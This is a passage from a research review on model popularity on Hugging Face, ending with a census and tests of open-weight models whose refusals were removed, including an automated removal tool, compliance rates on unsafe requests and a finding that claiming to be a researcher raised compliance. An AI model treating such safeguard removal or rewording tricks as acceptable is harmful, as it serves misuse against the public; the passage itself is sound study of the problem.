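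Larger campaigns to inflate popularity occur outside experiments. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched five and a half years of GitHub records for suspicious patterns, such as groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within a short time. They identified 18,617 repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns. For a subset, they estimated how new stars in one month related to real stars in later months. A 10% increase in real stars was associated with about 3.6% more real stars the next month, and a 10% increase in fake stars with about 0.7% more. After two months, the association with fake stars turned negative.

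He and colleagues warn that these figures are weak evidence of causation. For example, an inexperienced maintainer might both buy stars and fail to attract real ones. The figure for real stars has a similar problem, because an improving project will gain stars month after month even if nobody looks at the count.

A search found no randomized or natural experiment of this kind on a model hub. Someone got a fake repository to the top of Hugging Face's trending list in 2026, but that incident had no control group.

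### From songs to models

Copying should matter less on a model hub than it does for songs, which are a matter of taste, because a user can test whether a model writes working code or refuses a certain request. Shen and Sood suggest this as one reason for their results, since a developer who adds a bad package may have to repair the damage and so has good reason to examine it first. The argument is weaker for someone choosing a model to chat with, since a bad choice may waste only a few hours, and for packages picked by an AI coding tool with little human oversight.

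Even when testing is easy, it helps people judge only the products they try. In the music market, where a trial took a few minutes and there were only 48 songs, the median participant listened to one. Models usually take longer to download and try, and Hugging Face has millions of them. Most users will test a handful at most, and popularity can influence which ones they pick. Popularity also affects choices outside entertainment. In a field experiment on a wedding-vendor listing site, *Long Tail or Steep Tail?* found that the most popular vendors gained even more when customers could see where earlier customers had clicked.

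Hub downloads also differ from music downloads in that people download a model before trying it, which could make false popularity last longer. Participants in the music market had to listen to a song before they could download it, so a download usually meant that they liked it. On a hub, someone who tests a model for ten minutes and deletes it adds as much to its download count as someone who uses it every day. People can try a model before liking it or making a derivative, but they don't have to.

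The music market's counts never expired, but Hugging Face's count covers only the last 30 days, so a model has to keep attracting downloads to keep its lead.

Some traits are also easier to check than others. A user can tell within a minute whether a model refuses the requests they care about, so users who dislike refusals can quickly drop a popular model that refuses too often. It takes much longer to find out whether a model can work through thirty steps on its own without a serious mistake. People may therefore rely more on popularity when they choose models for agentic work.

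### How often the preferred model wins

To see how copying affects the outcome, suppose a hub has two versions of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, that differ only in how often they refuse. Users slightly prefer the version that refuses less, by odds of 1.1 to 1. If 1,000 users choose independently, the version that refuses more will still get more downloads about 6% of the time.

Now suppose users also follow the crowd. Each user's odds of choosing the preferred copy are

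1.1 × (1 + its downloads) / (1 + the other copy's downloads)

The less-preferred copy now finishes ahead about a third of the time. Adding more users helps little, because the counts they see already reflect early luck. Even after 100,000 downloads, the less-preferred copy leads about a quarter of the time. With a stronger preference of 2 to 1, it leads after 1,000 downloads in fewer than 1% of reruns. Similarly, the best songs in the music market rarely did badly, while middling ones could end up almost anywhere.

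Real users probably copy each other less than in the formula, where doubling a copy's count roughly doubles its odds of being chosen. Shen and Sood raised the median package's downloads from about 20 to 100 and detected no effect on later choices. The true figure for a hub is presumably between 6% and a third, and it may be closer to a third for users who choose from a sorted list.

Even a large gap in downloads between a single pair of models is therefore poor evidence of a slight preference. With copying as strong as in the formula and 1,000 downloads per pair, a researcher would need roughly 80 matched pairs from separate model families to have a good chance of distinguishing a preference of 1.1 to 1 from no preference.

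## Hub records: which models are downloaded, liked and built upon

Without experiments on hubs, researchers have to rely on records of ordinary use, which cover millions of models. These records consist of download and like counts, metadata, and family trees that link models to their parents.

### What a download count captures

Longpre and colleagues consider downloads the most reliable available measure of how much people use open-weight models, though a proxy. Automatic downloads skew the raw counts toward models from before 2023. Counting one download per user per day removes only part of this traffic, since a server that loads a model every morning still adds 365 downloads a year. Ignoring downloads more than a year after a model's creation removes more of it, but also leaves out people who deliberately keep using an older model.

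The dataset includes only models that were public when the researchers collected it, so any model that Hugging Face or the uploader had already taken down is missing, along with its download history. If models with their refusals removed are taken down more often than others, any study that uses such data will underestimate their popularity.

Automated use may also explain which model was downloaded most in 2025. In the snapshot of 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, it was a classifier that detects explicit images. The study suggests that people use it for content moderation, and a moderation system may download the file each time a new server starts. A different model, the image generator FLUX.1-dev, had the most models built from it.

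In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with a reported 244,000 downloads. That figure doesn't measure how many people the repository deceived, because a script can download the same files repeatedly, as Shen and Sood did with Python packages. Real users may have made the requests, probably attracted by OpenAI's name, or a script may have made them and the ranking failed to filter them out. Neither explanation involves how a model behaves, so a place at the top of the list is weak evidence of what users want from a model.

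### How concentrated downloads are

Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen write in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026) that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of all downloads. They put the hub at over two million models, so 0.0015% would be about 30. If they are right, all other models, including nearly every community fine-tune, share the remaining 5%, and it hardly matters which of them are popular.

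The figures from Longpre and colleagues make this very unlikely. After their filtering, the most popular model of all time had 2.9% of downloads and the ninth had 0.8%. Even if each of the next 21 had matched the ninth, the top 30 would have had only about 32%. The 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week from June 2020 to August 2025 drew 49.6% of downloads, and another 848,000 or so drew 48%.

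The two studies count downloads differently, and raw counts would give older popular models a larger share. But this seems unlikely to explain why the top 30 models have a third of downloads in one study and 95% in the other. Kahana and colleagues may have printed a fraction as a percentage. A fraction of 0.0015 would mean about 3,000 models, close to the 2,875 above, although their share of downloads would still be almost twice as large.

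Figures for the least popular models also differ. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, about 45% of the hub at the time. In 2026, the hub itself reported that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads, which would leave fewer than 500,000 with 200 or more on a hub of about three million. A model's lifetime downloads cannot fall, so the two figures must have been counted differently.

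Parts of the hub are more concentrated than the whole. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) found that the 100 most popular of 1,207 models that label text as positive, negative or neutral had over 99.99% of the downloads in August 2024. Within the family tree of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, Kahana and colleagues found that the official base model and instruction-tuned release accounted for more than 80% of downloads, with the rest spread among community derivatives.

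Across the hub as a whole, however, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues, while the share going to individual users' models rose from 17% to 39%. Downloads became less concentrated for several years, then began to concentrate again in 2025 with the success of DeepSeek and Qwen.

### Downloads of derivatives, and derivatives of derivatives

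Longpre and colleagues had annotators trace the origins of the 2,875 most-downloaded models to find out what share of downloads goes to derivatives. Fine-tunes had 21% of the sample's downloads, models with continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of ordinary data) had 16%, and quantized copies had 4%. Models derived a second time had smaller shares, the largest being 7% for those given another round of pretraining.

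These figures are averages over five years, and the mix has changed. The share of downloads going to quantized models rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, while the share going to merges fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025.

The 21% for fine-tunes includes both community fine-tunes and companies' own instruction-tuned releases, which also count as derivatives. The sample also contains image and speech models, and it covers only each week's most downloaded models, so a fine-tune with a few hundred users would not appear. The share of downloads going to community fine-tunes of language models is still unknown.

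Hub records can also show which models people build on. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found 147 models over five generations in the family tree of IBM's language model Granite 3.1. Five of the base model's eighteen children were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized copies. Only two, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. The study reports that across the hub, too, adapters and quantized copies are much less likely than fine-tunes to have children. So a quantized copy may get most of a family's downloads even though few or no later models are built on it.

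Makers of fine-tunes evidently start from a small number of famous models. The study found 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent and about 119.8 million pairs of siblings, which means the average fine-tune had roughly 1,250 siblings.

Selection has its largest effects when it acts over many generations, as in dog breeding, where breeders choose the parents of each new generation. On Hugging Face, only 40,922 of the 191,072 fine-tunes, or 21%, had a recorded grandparent. The recorded share that community makers built on other community fine-tunes must be lower still, because some of the 40,922 came from official instruction-tuned releases, which often name the company's base model as their own parent. Some lineages run to nearly 40 generations, but most recorded fine-tunes are one step from the root of their tree. Their makers chose among official releases, so the popularity of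 other people's fine-tunes did not affect their starting weights.

Many uploaders do not name a parent, however, so the real family trees are probably deeper than the recorded ones.

### What popular models have in common

Wu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of popular and unpopular models. They included only repositories of at least 300 MiB, which will have excluded many adapters as well as repositories that contain no model. They compared the top 10% of their 66,909 models with the bottom 80%, once by downloads and once by likes, and left out the 10% in between to make the contrast clearer.

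The study covered 31 features of each model. About half concerned documentation, such as the length of the model card and the number of code examples. The others concerned the files, the metadata and the software the model works with. In a sample this large, nearly every feature differed between the two groups by more than chance would explain, but most differences were tiny. Only 13 features showed even a small effect size for downloads, and only 8 did for likes.

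Card length had the largest effect. The median card had 451 words among the most downloaded models and 234 among the least downloaded, and the gap for likes was similar. The groups still overlapped a great deal. A randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time.

Combining the features predicts popularity better. Wu and colleagues trained several programs called classifiers to tell popular models from unpopular ones. They scored each one by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random popular model above a random unpopular one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best classifier reached 0.861 for downloads and 0.848 for likes. Still, the downloads version identified only 44% of the popular models, and 39% of the models it labeled popular were not.

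The researchers measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values among the models and recording how much the AUC fell. Card length mattered most for both downloads and likes, but shuffling it lowered the AUC by only 0.035 and 0.067 respectively, so no single feature accounted for most of the classifier's success.

Wu and colleagues stress that these findings do not establish that a long card makes a model popular. Well-known companies have the resources to write good documentation, and a maker whose model becomes popular has a reason to improve the card afterwards. The 31 features do not include the maker's reputation, the parent model or the model's age, even though likes accumulate with time. The researchers found nearly the same results when they excluded the 1% most-downloaded models. This check rules out distortion by a few extreme counts, but not by automated downloads spread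 over thousands of ordinary models.

The features also leave out refusals and agentic behaviour. A classifier could reach 0.861 without them even if users cared strongly about both, because it needs only features that correlate with popularity. If refusal-removed models were popular and their makers tended to write long cards, for example, card length would predict some of the popularity that the missing refusals caused. The closest the study came to measuring a safety trait was a reading of 18 popular cards, 12 of which discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. The researchers did not read a matching sample of unpopular cards, so it's unclear whether popular cards discuss these topics more often.

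Quantized copies made up 14.7% of the most-liked models and 31.1% of the least-liked, but their share differed negligibly between the most- and least-downloaded. Wu and colleagues suggest that people download a quantized copy without liking it because they see it as a convenient version of a model they already know. Many refusal-removed models are also quantized, so a researcher who compared their likes with those of full-precision models might conclude that users dislike the missing refusals, when users are only less likely to click "like" on a quantized copy.

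The features associated with popularity also vary by type of maker. Classifiers trained on one type, such as companies, and tested on another, such as universities, had an AUC 0.16 to 0.17 lower on average than those trained and tested on the same type. Findings about company releases may therefore not apply to hobbyists' fine-tunes.

### Whether the popular models perform best

If users can tell which models are good, popularity should follow performance. Kahana and colleagues tested this in four family trees, two from Qwen2.5 and one each from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. From each tree they took the most popular fine-tunes and adapters, plus some chosen at random. Many would not run, which left 2,026. They tested each on the same 2,500 questions on science, common sense, general knowledge, programming and grade-school maths. Models in the same tree are about the same size and cost about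 the same to run, so price should not explain why people prefer one to another.

The researchers define a "hidden gem" as a model outside the top 1% by downloads that is in the top 1% by score and beats every model in the popular group. They found one in every tree for every subject. In the Llama tree, a rarely downloaded model answered 96.0% of the maths questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the popular choice. The largest gap was in the Mistral tree, where the maths scores were 80.7% and 40.6%.

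Kahana and colleagues conclude that users do not reliably find the best models, mainly because they lack information. Of the 24 gems, 19 had no performance figures on their model cards, and another three had figures only for unrelated tasks.

The Llama model with 96.0% is an exception. Details in the paper's appendix indicate that it is Nvidia's own maths fine-tune, and its card gives results for the same maths test. A famous maker and relevant documentation were not enough to make it popular. Perhaps most people who download a Llama model want a general assistant rather than a specialist in school maths. If so, they didn't overlook a model that would have suited them better.

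Overall scores across all five subjects are a fairer test of that explanation. The table compares the best official release in each tree with a randomly picked model and with the best model Kahana and colleagues found.

| Family tree | Random model | Best official release | Best model | Rank of official release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | about 57th of 479 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 30th of 650 |
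| Mistral-7B | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 62nd of 280 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 41st of 617 |

In three of the trees, the official release scored less than four points below the best model. The 0.8-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B may be due to chance, since luck can easily shift a score on 2,500 questions by that much, and the top scorer among 650 models is likely to have been lucky. A model picked at random would have scored 11 to 18 points below the official release. Choosing the popular model is therefore sensible for a user who cannot test hundreds of others, though in the Mistral tree it meant a large loss in score.

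Users of Qwen2.5-3B overwhelmingly took the official versions, even though official releases generally refuse some requests. Hendrycks's argument suggests that users should prefer a model that refuses less, if it is otherwise as good. These users may not mind the refusals, may never have looked at the alternatives, or may trust Alibaba more than a stranger. Kahana and colleagues did not measure refusals, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

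The researchers developed a search method that tests every model with relatively few questions. It asks each model a few, drops all but 100, and then asks those 100 more questions in several rounds. With an average of 50 questions per model, it typically found one of the best four in the tree. A hub could run a similar search for compliance rates, which would give users a measure besides popularity.

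Kadasi and colleagues tested the 500 most-downloaded of their sentiment models on tweets, product reviews and financial news, and found an even weaker link between popularity and performance. The rank correlation between downloads and performance ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, depending on the type of text and how hard it was to classify. After they trained every model further on the same data, most of the correlations became slightly negative.

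These figures probably understate what users know. The 400 least popular of the 500 models together had less than 0.01% of all downloads, so their order was close to arbitrary and would have weakened any correlation. The tests also didn't account for what some models were for. The tweets were in English, but one of the models was German. It ranked 12th in downloads and 266th in performance on the easier tweets, and Kadasi and colleagues offer it as an example of a model that is more popular than its quality warrants.

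Users who read the model cards may not have done much better, because Kadasi and colleagues report that about 88% of makers overstated their models' performance. The models studied were small classifiers from 2024 or earlier, which companies often build into automated systems, so the results may not carry over to chat models that people talk to directly.

### What changes between parent and child

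*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* comes closest to a study of inheritance. It treats a model's metadata (its licence, languages, task and other tags) like DNA and measures how similar two models are by the terms they share, giving rare terms more weight. Models from the same family tree had more similar metadata than random pairs did.

A second, less expected result was that siblings were more alike than a parent and its child. If each child differed from its parent at random, siblings would be less alike, because two separate sets of changes would lie between them, so siblings must tend to change in the same direction. Suppose Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, lists twelve languages and a restrictive licence. If most of its fine-tunes list only English and a permissive licence, those fine-tunes will match each other better than they match Larch.

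About 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models involved a change of licence. The researchers listed the twenty most common licences in an order such that 84% of these changes went towards the end of the list. The licences near the start were mostly company licences, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, and others that restrict how people may use a model. Those near the end were permissive licences and "copyleft" ones, which require anyone who shares a modified version to use the same terms.

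Some of these changes may break the terms of the original licence. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, which forbids some uses, such as sexual chatbots. Gemma derivatives most often switch to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which forbids those uses. Changing the licence tag doesn't change the weights, so the derivative may still refuse requests that the new licence allows.

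A derivative's model card is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, and the lists shift towards English.

The study attributes these trends to pressures in the environment, such as a preference for openness or a large market for English-language products. That may be right, but the trends could have arisen without users preferring anything. They are changes between parent and child models, which makes them transmission bias rather than selection. Evidence of selection for permissive licences would be that models with such licences have more children than similar models without them, which the study did not test.

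Some of the changes may not be deliberate. Phrases that mark automatically generated text appear on the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but hardly ever on those of merges and quantized copies. The researchers infer that training software writes this text. The same software could also fill in other fields, and siblings whose makers used the same program would resemble each other for that reason alone.

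Although makers of derivatives were loosening licences, downloads moved slightly towards models with stricter terms or none on record. According to Longpre and colleagues, the share of downloads going to models with open-use licences was about a tenth lower in 2025 than before.

Card length shows a similar conflict. Wu and colleagues found that popular models have longer cards, but cards get shorter with each generation. If popular models also have more derivatives, then in the terms of the Price equation, selection favours long cards while transmission bias shortens them. Anyone who looked only at the falling average would then wrongly conclude that selection favours short cards. The same mistake is possible with refusals, which could become rarer in later models because fine-tuning weakens them, even if users prefer the models that keep them.

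A model's tags cannot show whether this is happening, since two derivatives with identical metadata may respond to an unsafe request in opposite ways.

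## Counts and tests of models with refusals removed

Model hubs have no field showing whether a model's refusals have been removed. To count such models, researchers have to infer this from names, descriptions and related models, then run a sample to check. Three studies have done at least part of this on Hugging Face since 2025.

### Finding the models

The simplest way to count models with refusals removed is to search their names, tags and model cards for terms such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". Sokhansanj (2025) did this in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* and had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. His terms also included "roleplay" and "unlock", which may have caught some models with their refusals intact. The search would have missed models whose makers removed refusals without advertising it.

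Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, also used information about related models and datasets. This helps when, for example, a model card doesn't mention refusals but names a training dataset full of harmful answers. The researchers collected 17,104 candidate models and 1,309 datasets, linked each one to its parents and training data, and labelled some by hand. They then trained a neural network to label the rest, using each model's own description and those of its relatives. The network matched the hand labels 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a word search. Those labels came from makers' descriptions, so the percentages measure agreement with what makers claim.

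The network classed 11,598 models as uncensored, as of July 2025. Lin and colleagues use that word for any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with about 20 million downloads, is a base model released by the French company Mistral AI. Seven of the top ten are original releases from Mistral AI or the research group EleutherAI, and they account for about 40% of the list's downloads. Nobody had removed refusals from these seven, so the list's download figures greatly overstate the popularity of models with refusals removed.

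### The 10a Labs census

The most recent and detailed count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. It covers repositories published from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results and discard about 30% as irrelevant.

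That left 12,360 repositories. Of these, 3,471 were originals, whose makers had intentionally weakened the refusals. Another 8,164, or about 2.4 for every original, were compressed copies, mostly quantized, of models that already lacked refusals. The rest were 547 merges and 178 datasets.

GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The company did not run the models, and it searched only one model hub. It counted repositories, so the same weights can appear many times. Still, Sokhansanj had found 8,608 repositories with a similar search six months earlier, so a total of around ten thousand is believable.

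The ten thousand models and copies in the census are less than 0.5% of the 2.67 million repositories that Wu and colleagues counted on the hub in February 2026. Shares within model families are more informative, because the whole hub includes image and speech models. The census percentages imply about 3,750 refusal-removed repositories based on Alibaba's Qwen, or 2.5% of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face reported that summer. For Google's models, they imply about 1,200, or 1.5% of the 82,506 derivatives in the same report, as quoted by Constellation Research. The share for Meta's Llama is about 11%, but this may be too high, because Hugging Face's total would miss derivatives whose makers didn't name a parent model.

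Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest made 2,905 and takes public requests for models to compress. The second chose models whose names or tags suggested that refusals had been removed, and has since disappeared from the hub. The third is a student's account that compresses models of all kinds. 10a Labs estimates that refusal-removed models make up 80% of the first account's output, 74% of the second's and 6% of the third's. The 6% figure is doubtful, because the student's 364 copies would be only about 1.4% of the more than 26,000 models on that account. Perhaps the percentages refer only to the models that the search found. In that case, the largest account may also compress nearly everything and have no particular preference for models without refusals.

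One maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or about nine each, while everyone else's averaged about two. All these models had their refusals removed, so something else, such as the maker's reputation or choice of parent models, must explain the difference.

The overall figure of 2.4 copies per original cannot show selection either, because the census did not count copies of ordinary fine-tunes. If those also average 2.4 copies, removing refusals gives a model no advantage in this kind of reproduction.

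### Growth after an automated tool

Removing refusals used to require some knowledge of a model's internals. In late 2025 a developer released a free tool that automates the process. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. A little over half of the later originals were made with the tool. The number of accounts that had ever published an original rose from about 640 to at least 1,055.

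The tool doesn't account for all of the growth. Makers who used other methods, or didn't name their method, still published around 155 originals a month, well above the earlier average. But an average over 22 months doesn't show growth within that period, so it's hard to say how much of this increase was new.

The tool adds to transmission bias, not selection, because easier removal increases the supply of models with refusals removed even if users' preferences stay the same.

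The American broadcaster NPR reported in 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with the label for one removal method, up from about 600 in 2024 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July with any of three such labels. Both figures are lower than the census total, which is unsurprising because makers do not always use these labels.

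A third pair of figures comes from the tool's developer, who told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million total downloads. The interview appears in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Nobody seems to have checked either number independently. The census implies that only about 820 originals had been made with the tool by early March. Adding 2.4 copies of each brings the total to about 2,800 repositories, so the developer's count is plausible if it includes compressed copies. His download figure is harder to check, but it averages about 3,700 per model, compared with about 5,500 for the models in Sokhansanj's dataset that had download data.

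### What application developers chose

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software that uses refusal-removed models and found 1,643 applications. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. The company classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, with no category for harmless ones. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. Two security professionals on Lin's team reviewed 229 such applications by hand and judged 14 (about 6%) to be built for malicious purposes, all involving erotic role-play or storytelling. The malicious share evidently depends heavily on who is judging and what they count as malicious.

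New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool appeared and around the time that Ollama's registry, a catalogue of models that users can install with a single command, was maturing. Of the applications' description files, 43% mentioned Ollama and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. About 30% of the applications used one family of refusal-removed fine-tunes, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family's place in Ollama's registry. The company concludes that application growth followed ease of installation more closely than the number of models.

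If that is right, developers choose among refusal-removed models for a convenient format, a manageable size and a place in a popular catalogue, so the models that spread furthest would not necessarily be the most compliant. A model that refuses a fifth of unsafe requests but takes a minute to install may spread further than one that refuses almost nothing.

The finding does not show whether developers prefer refusal-removed models to ordinary ones. Every application in the sample uses or recommends a refusal-removed model, so the sample offers little basis for comparison. Ease of installation can't by itself explain why developers chose these models, because Ollama's registry also offers official models that are just as easy to install. Some developers probably wanted fewer refusals, and others may have followed a tutorial that happened to use such a model. A count of applications built on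 ordinary models from the same registry would help, because if both groups of applications grew at the same rate, the share using refusal-removed models did not increase.

The timing is weak evidence too. The surge in models began in November 2025, so developers had only a few months to respond before the census ended. AI applications of every kind may also have multiplied in 2025.

The maker of the 192 much-copied originals supplied models for only 109 applications, but these had 4,264 GitHub stars, more than a third of the total. The most starred projects therefore often used models outside the dominant family, though users may have starred them for the application, regardless of which model it ran.

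There is some evidence that developers choose models for their behaviour. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind 52 web applications and compared what each service offered with what the model's maker advertised. The two matched closely for about 85% of the services they classed as malicious. For example, an erotic role-play site ran a model advertised for erotic role-play. Some matches would occur by chance, since about 30% of the models on their list advertised that use.

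In a clearer case from the census, a company that sells access to AI models paid a well-known community maker for a fine-tune with fewer refusals. The company reports that the model refuses 2.2% of requests on its test. Community accounts then published 73 compressed copies. The company wanted fewer refusals, but the people who downloaded the copies may have chosen the model for other reasons.

### How often the models comply

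A label like "uncensored" doesn't prove that a model will comply with unsafe requests, so Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 such requests. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. The 74.1% that 10a Labs quotes for the modified models comes from the September 2025 preprint, and the 80.0% comes from the article published that October.

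GPT-5 judged the responses. On a random sample of 300 that Sokhansanj had labelled himself, GPT-5's labels for whether the model had complied matched his 99.7% of the time. The choice of judge matters, since labels from Meta's Llama 3.3 matched his only 68.3% of the time.

Compliance varied across models (standard deviation 11.4 percentage points) but did not depend on size. A model with 14 billion weights complied more often than many larger ones, so people can get a highly compliant model without expensive hardware.

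Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models within each family, although the most common size in his dataset was about 8 billion weights. He also did not select by downloads, so the 80.0% is not an average over the models people use. The unmodified group had only five models. One of them, a DeepSeek model, complied with 39% of the requests, and without it the group's average would have been about 14%.

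This test used "unsafe" broadly. Some requests were for help with phishing or making drugs, but others tested Chinese content rules, including one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many users outside China would consider a refusal to write that poem a fault. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, a category that included phishing and drugs, rose from nearly zero in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones. Compliance rose least for requests for biased or stereotyped content.

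Sokhansanj mostly compared modified models with other models' parents. Lin and colleagues compared derivatives with their own parents. They tested four methods of making derivatives, with 12 derivatives per method and 55 harmful requests. The table shows the share of responses without a recognisable refusal.

| How the maker produced the derivative | Parents | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 20.6% | 77.6% |
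| Editing the weights directly | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Derivatives in the first two groups mostly did not refuse, although their parents mostly did. The merges and compressed copies came largely from parents that had already lost their refusals, and they did not regain them. Low refusal is therefore highly heritable when people compress a model, as most accounts in the census were doing. With only 12 models per group, the small differences in the last two rows may be due to chance.

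Lin and colleagues detected refusals by searching for 227 typical phrases. This method counts a nonsensical answer as a response and may miss an unusually worded refusal. Their figures are not directly comparable with Sokhansanj's, because he counted nonsense as a failure to comply.

In 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, published a pilot test in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models requests related to terrorism. The two models with refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole test, average compliance rose from 17% when the user admitted a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. A user who is refused may therefore only need to reword the request, which reduces the advantage of switching to a modified model.

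### Their share of downloads

The models Sokhansanj counted had 43.1 million downloads in total, not including 837 repositories without download data. At the time, Alibaba's official Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million.

The 43.1 million downloads are hard to compare with the whole hub's because no published total covers the same models and period. Figures reproduced in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* imply that popular new models had about 6.1 billion downloads in 2025, including 851 million for individual users' models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks about 1,500 mainstream language models, gives more than 3 billion downloads from November 2023 to March 2026.

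Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 base models, and more than 500 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Sokhansanj did not report downloads by family, but about 18% of the repositories he studied were derived from recent Qwen models and 51% from Llama models. If downloads were divided in the same proportions, the Qwen derivatives had about 7.6 million and the Llama derivatives about 22 million.

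CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, quotes a Hugging Face report from August that puts Qwen's 2026 downloads at about 2.045 billion. Fortune (2026) quotes 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, so the three total about 2.7 billion.

| Refusal-removed models | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 43.1 million, up to September 2025 | 6.1 billion, popular new models in 2025 | 0.7% |
| 43.1 million, up to September 2025 | 851 million, individual users' new models in 2025 | 5% |
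| 43.1 million, up to September 2025 | 3 billion, mainstream language models, late 2023 to early 2026 | 1.4% |
| 7.6 million (estimate), Qwen derivatives | 750 million, smaller Qwen2.5 models in 2025 | 1% |
| 22 million (estimate), Llama derivatives | 500 million, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 | 4% |
| 13 million, one tool's models, by the toolmaker's own claim | 2.7 billion, Qwen, Google and Meta in 2026 | 0.5% |

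Models with refusals removed seem to account for about 1% of language-model downloads, though that estimate could be several times too high or too low. Sokhansanj's count of 43.1 million downloads covers more than two years, while some of the totals it is compared with cover only one, which makes those ratios too high. On the other hand, he missed models that didn't advertise that their refusals had been removed, and Hugging Face's counter doesn't include installations from Ollama's registry. The totals are also inconsistent. The ATOM figure for 1,500 models over more than two years is barely higher than Hugging Face's for three companies in part of 2026, so either downloads grew extremely fast or the two sources count differently.

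At 1% of downloads, refusal-removed models have little effect on how often the average downloaded model complies with unsafe requests. If they comply with 80.0% of such requests and the other models comply with 19.2%, the average is 19.8%. Doubling their share of downloads would raise the average by another 0.6 percentage points. Among individual users' models, where their share may be nearer 5%, doubling it would raise the average by about 3 points.

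We also can't tell from these shares whether removing refusals makes a model more popular. Official models come from well-known developers, and large companies download them automatically. A fairer comparison would be with other community fine-tunes of the same parent models, but none of the three studies made it.

Downloads of refusal-removed models are highly concentrated, with five accounts receiving 60.6% and twenty receiving 85.8%. Sokhansanj suggests that users prefer makers with established reputations, which would also make cumulative advantage possible.

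Sokhansanj also reports that quantized copies were 47.5% of the repositories but had only 10.1% of the downloads, from which he concludes, probably wrongly, that people mostly use the full-precision versions. In his dataset, one account has 9.2 million downloads, 21.5% of the total, and 10a Labs identifies that account as the largest maker of quantized copies. He labelled a model as full precision unless its metadata indicated otherwise, so he presumably misclassified many quantized copies. If so, smaller file size may explain much of the popularity of refusal-removed models.

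### What removing refusals costs in capability

In 2026 an independent tester measured what else a popular version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had lost when its refusals were removed. The modified version had about 216,000 downloads at the time. The tester ran the original and the modified version on two standard multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers school and university subjects such as history, medicine and mathematics, and TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, such as the belief that juice fasts remove toxins from the body.

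| Test | Original | Refusals removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 84.44% | 83.78% | −0.66 |
| MMLU, humanities | 78.47% | 77.05% | −1.42 |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 40.27% | 34.52% | −5.75 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | 58.25% | 51.39% | −6.87 |

The MMLU loss is so small that it may be partly noise. The TruthfulQA loss is more serious, and Arditi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in other models in 2024. The tester suggests that removing refusals may have pushed the model toward agreeing with popular beliefs, or that some TruthfulQA questions resemble questions that models refuse. The maker describes this version as crude, so a more careful one might have lost less. The test covered only multiple-choice questions, not longer tasks such as writing a program, where small errors can accumulate.

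There is little other evidence on how much removing refusals harms a model's performance. In Sokhansanj's test, about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, while the unmodified models produced none. His article says that modified models perform comparably on harmless tasks, but he tested only unsafe requests. The Combating Terrorism Center article warns that removing refusals from the largest models has uncertain results and often degrades them. The harm may therefore increase with model size, though few people can run the largest models at home.

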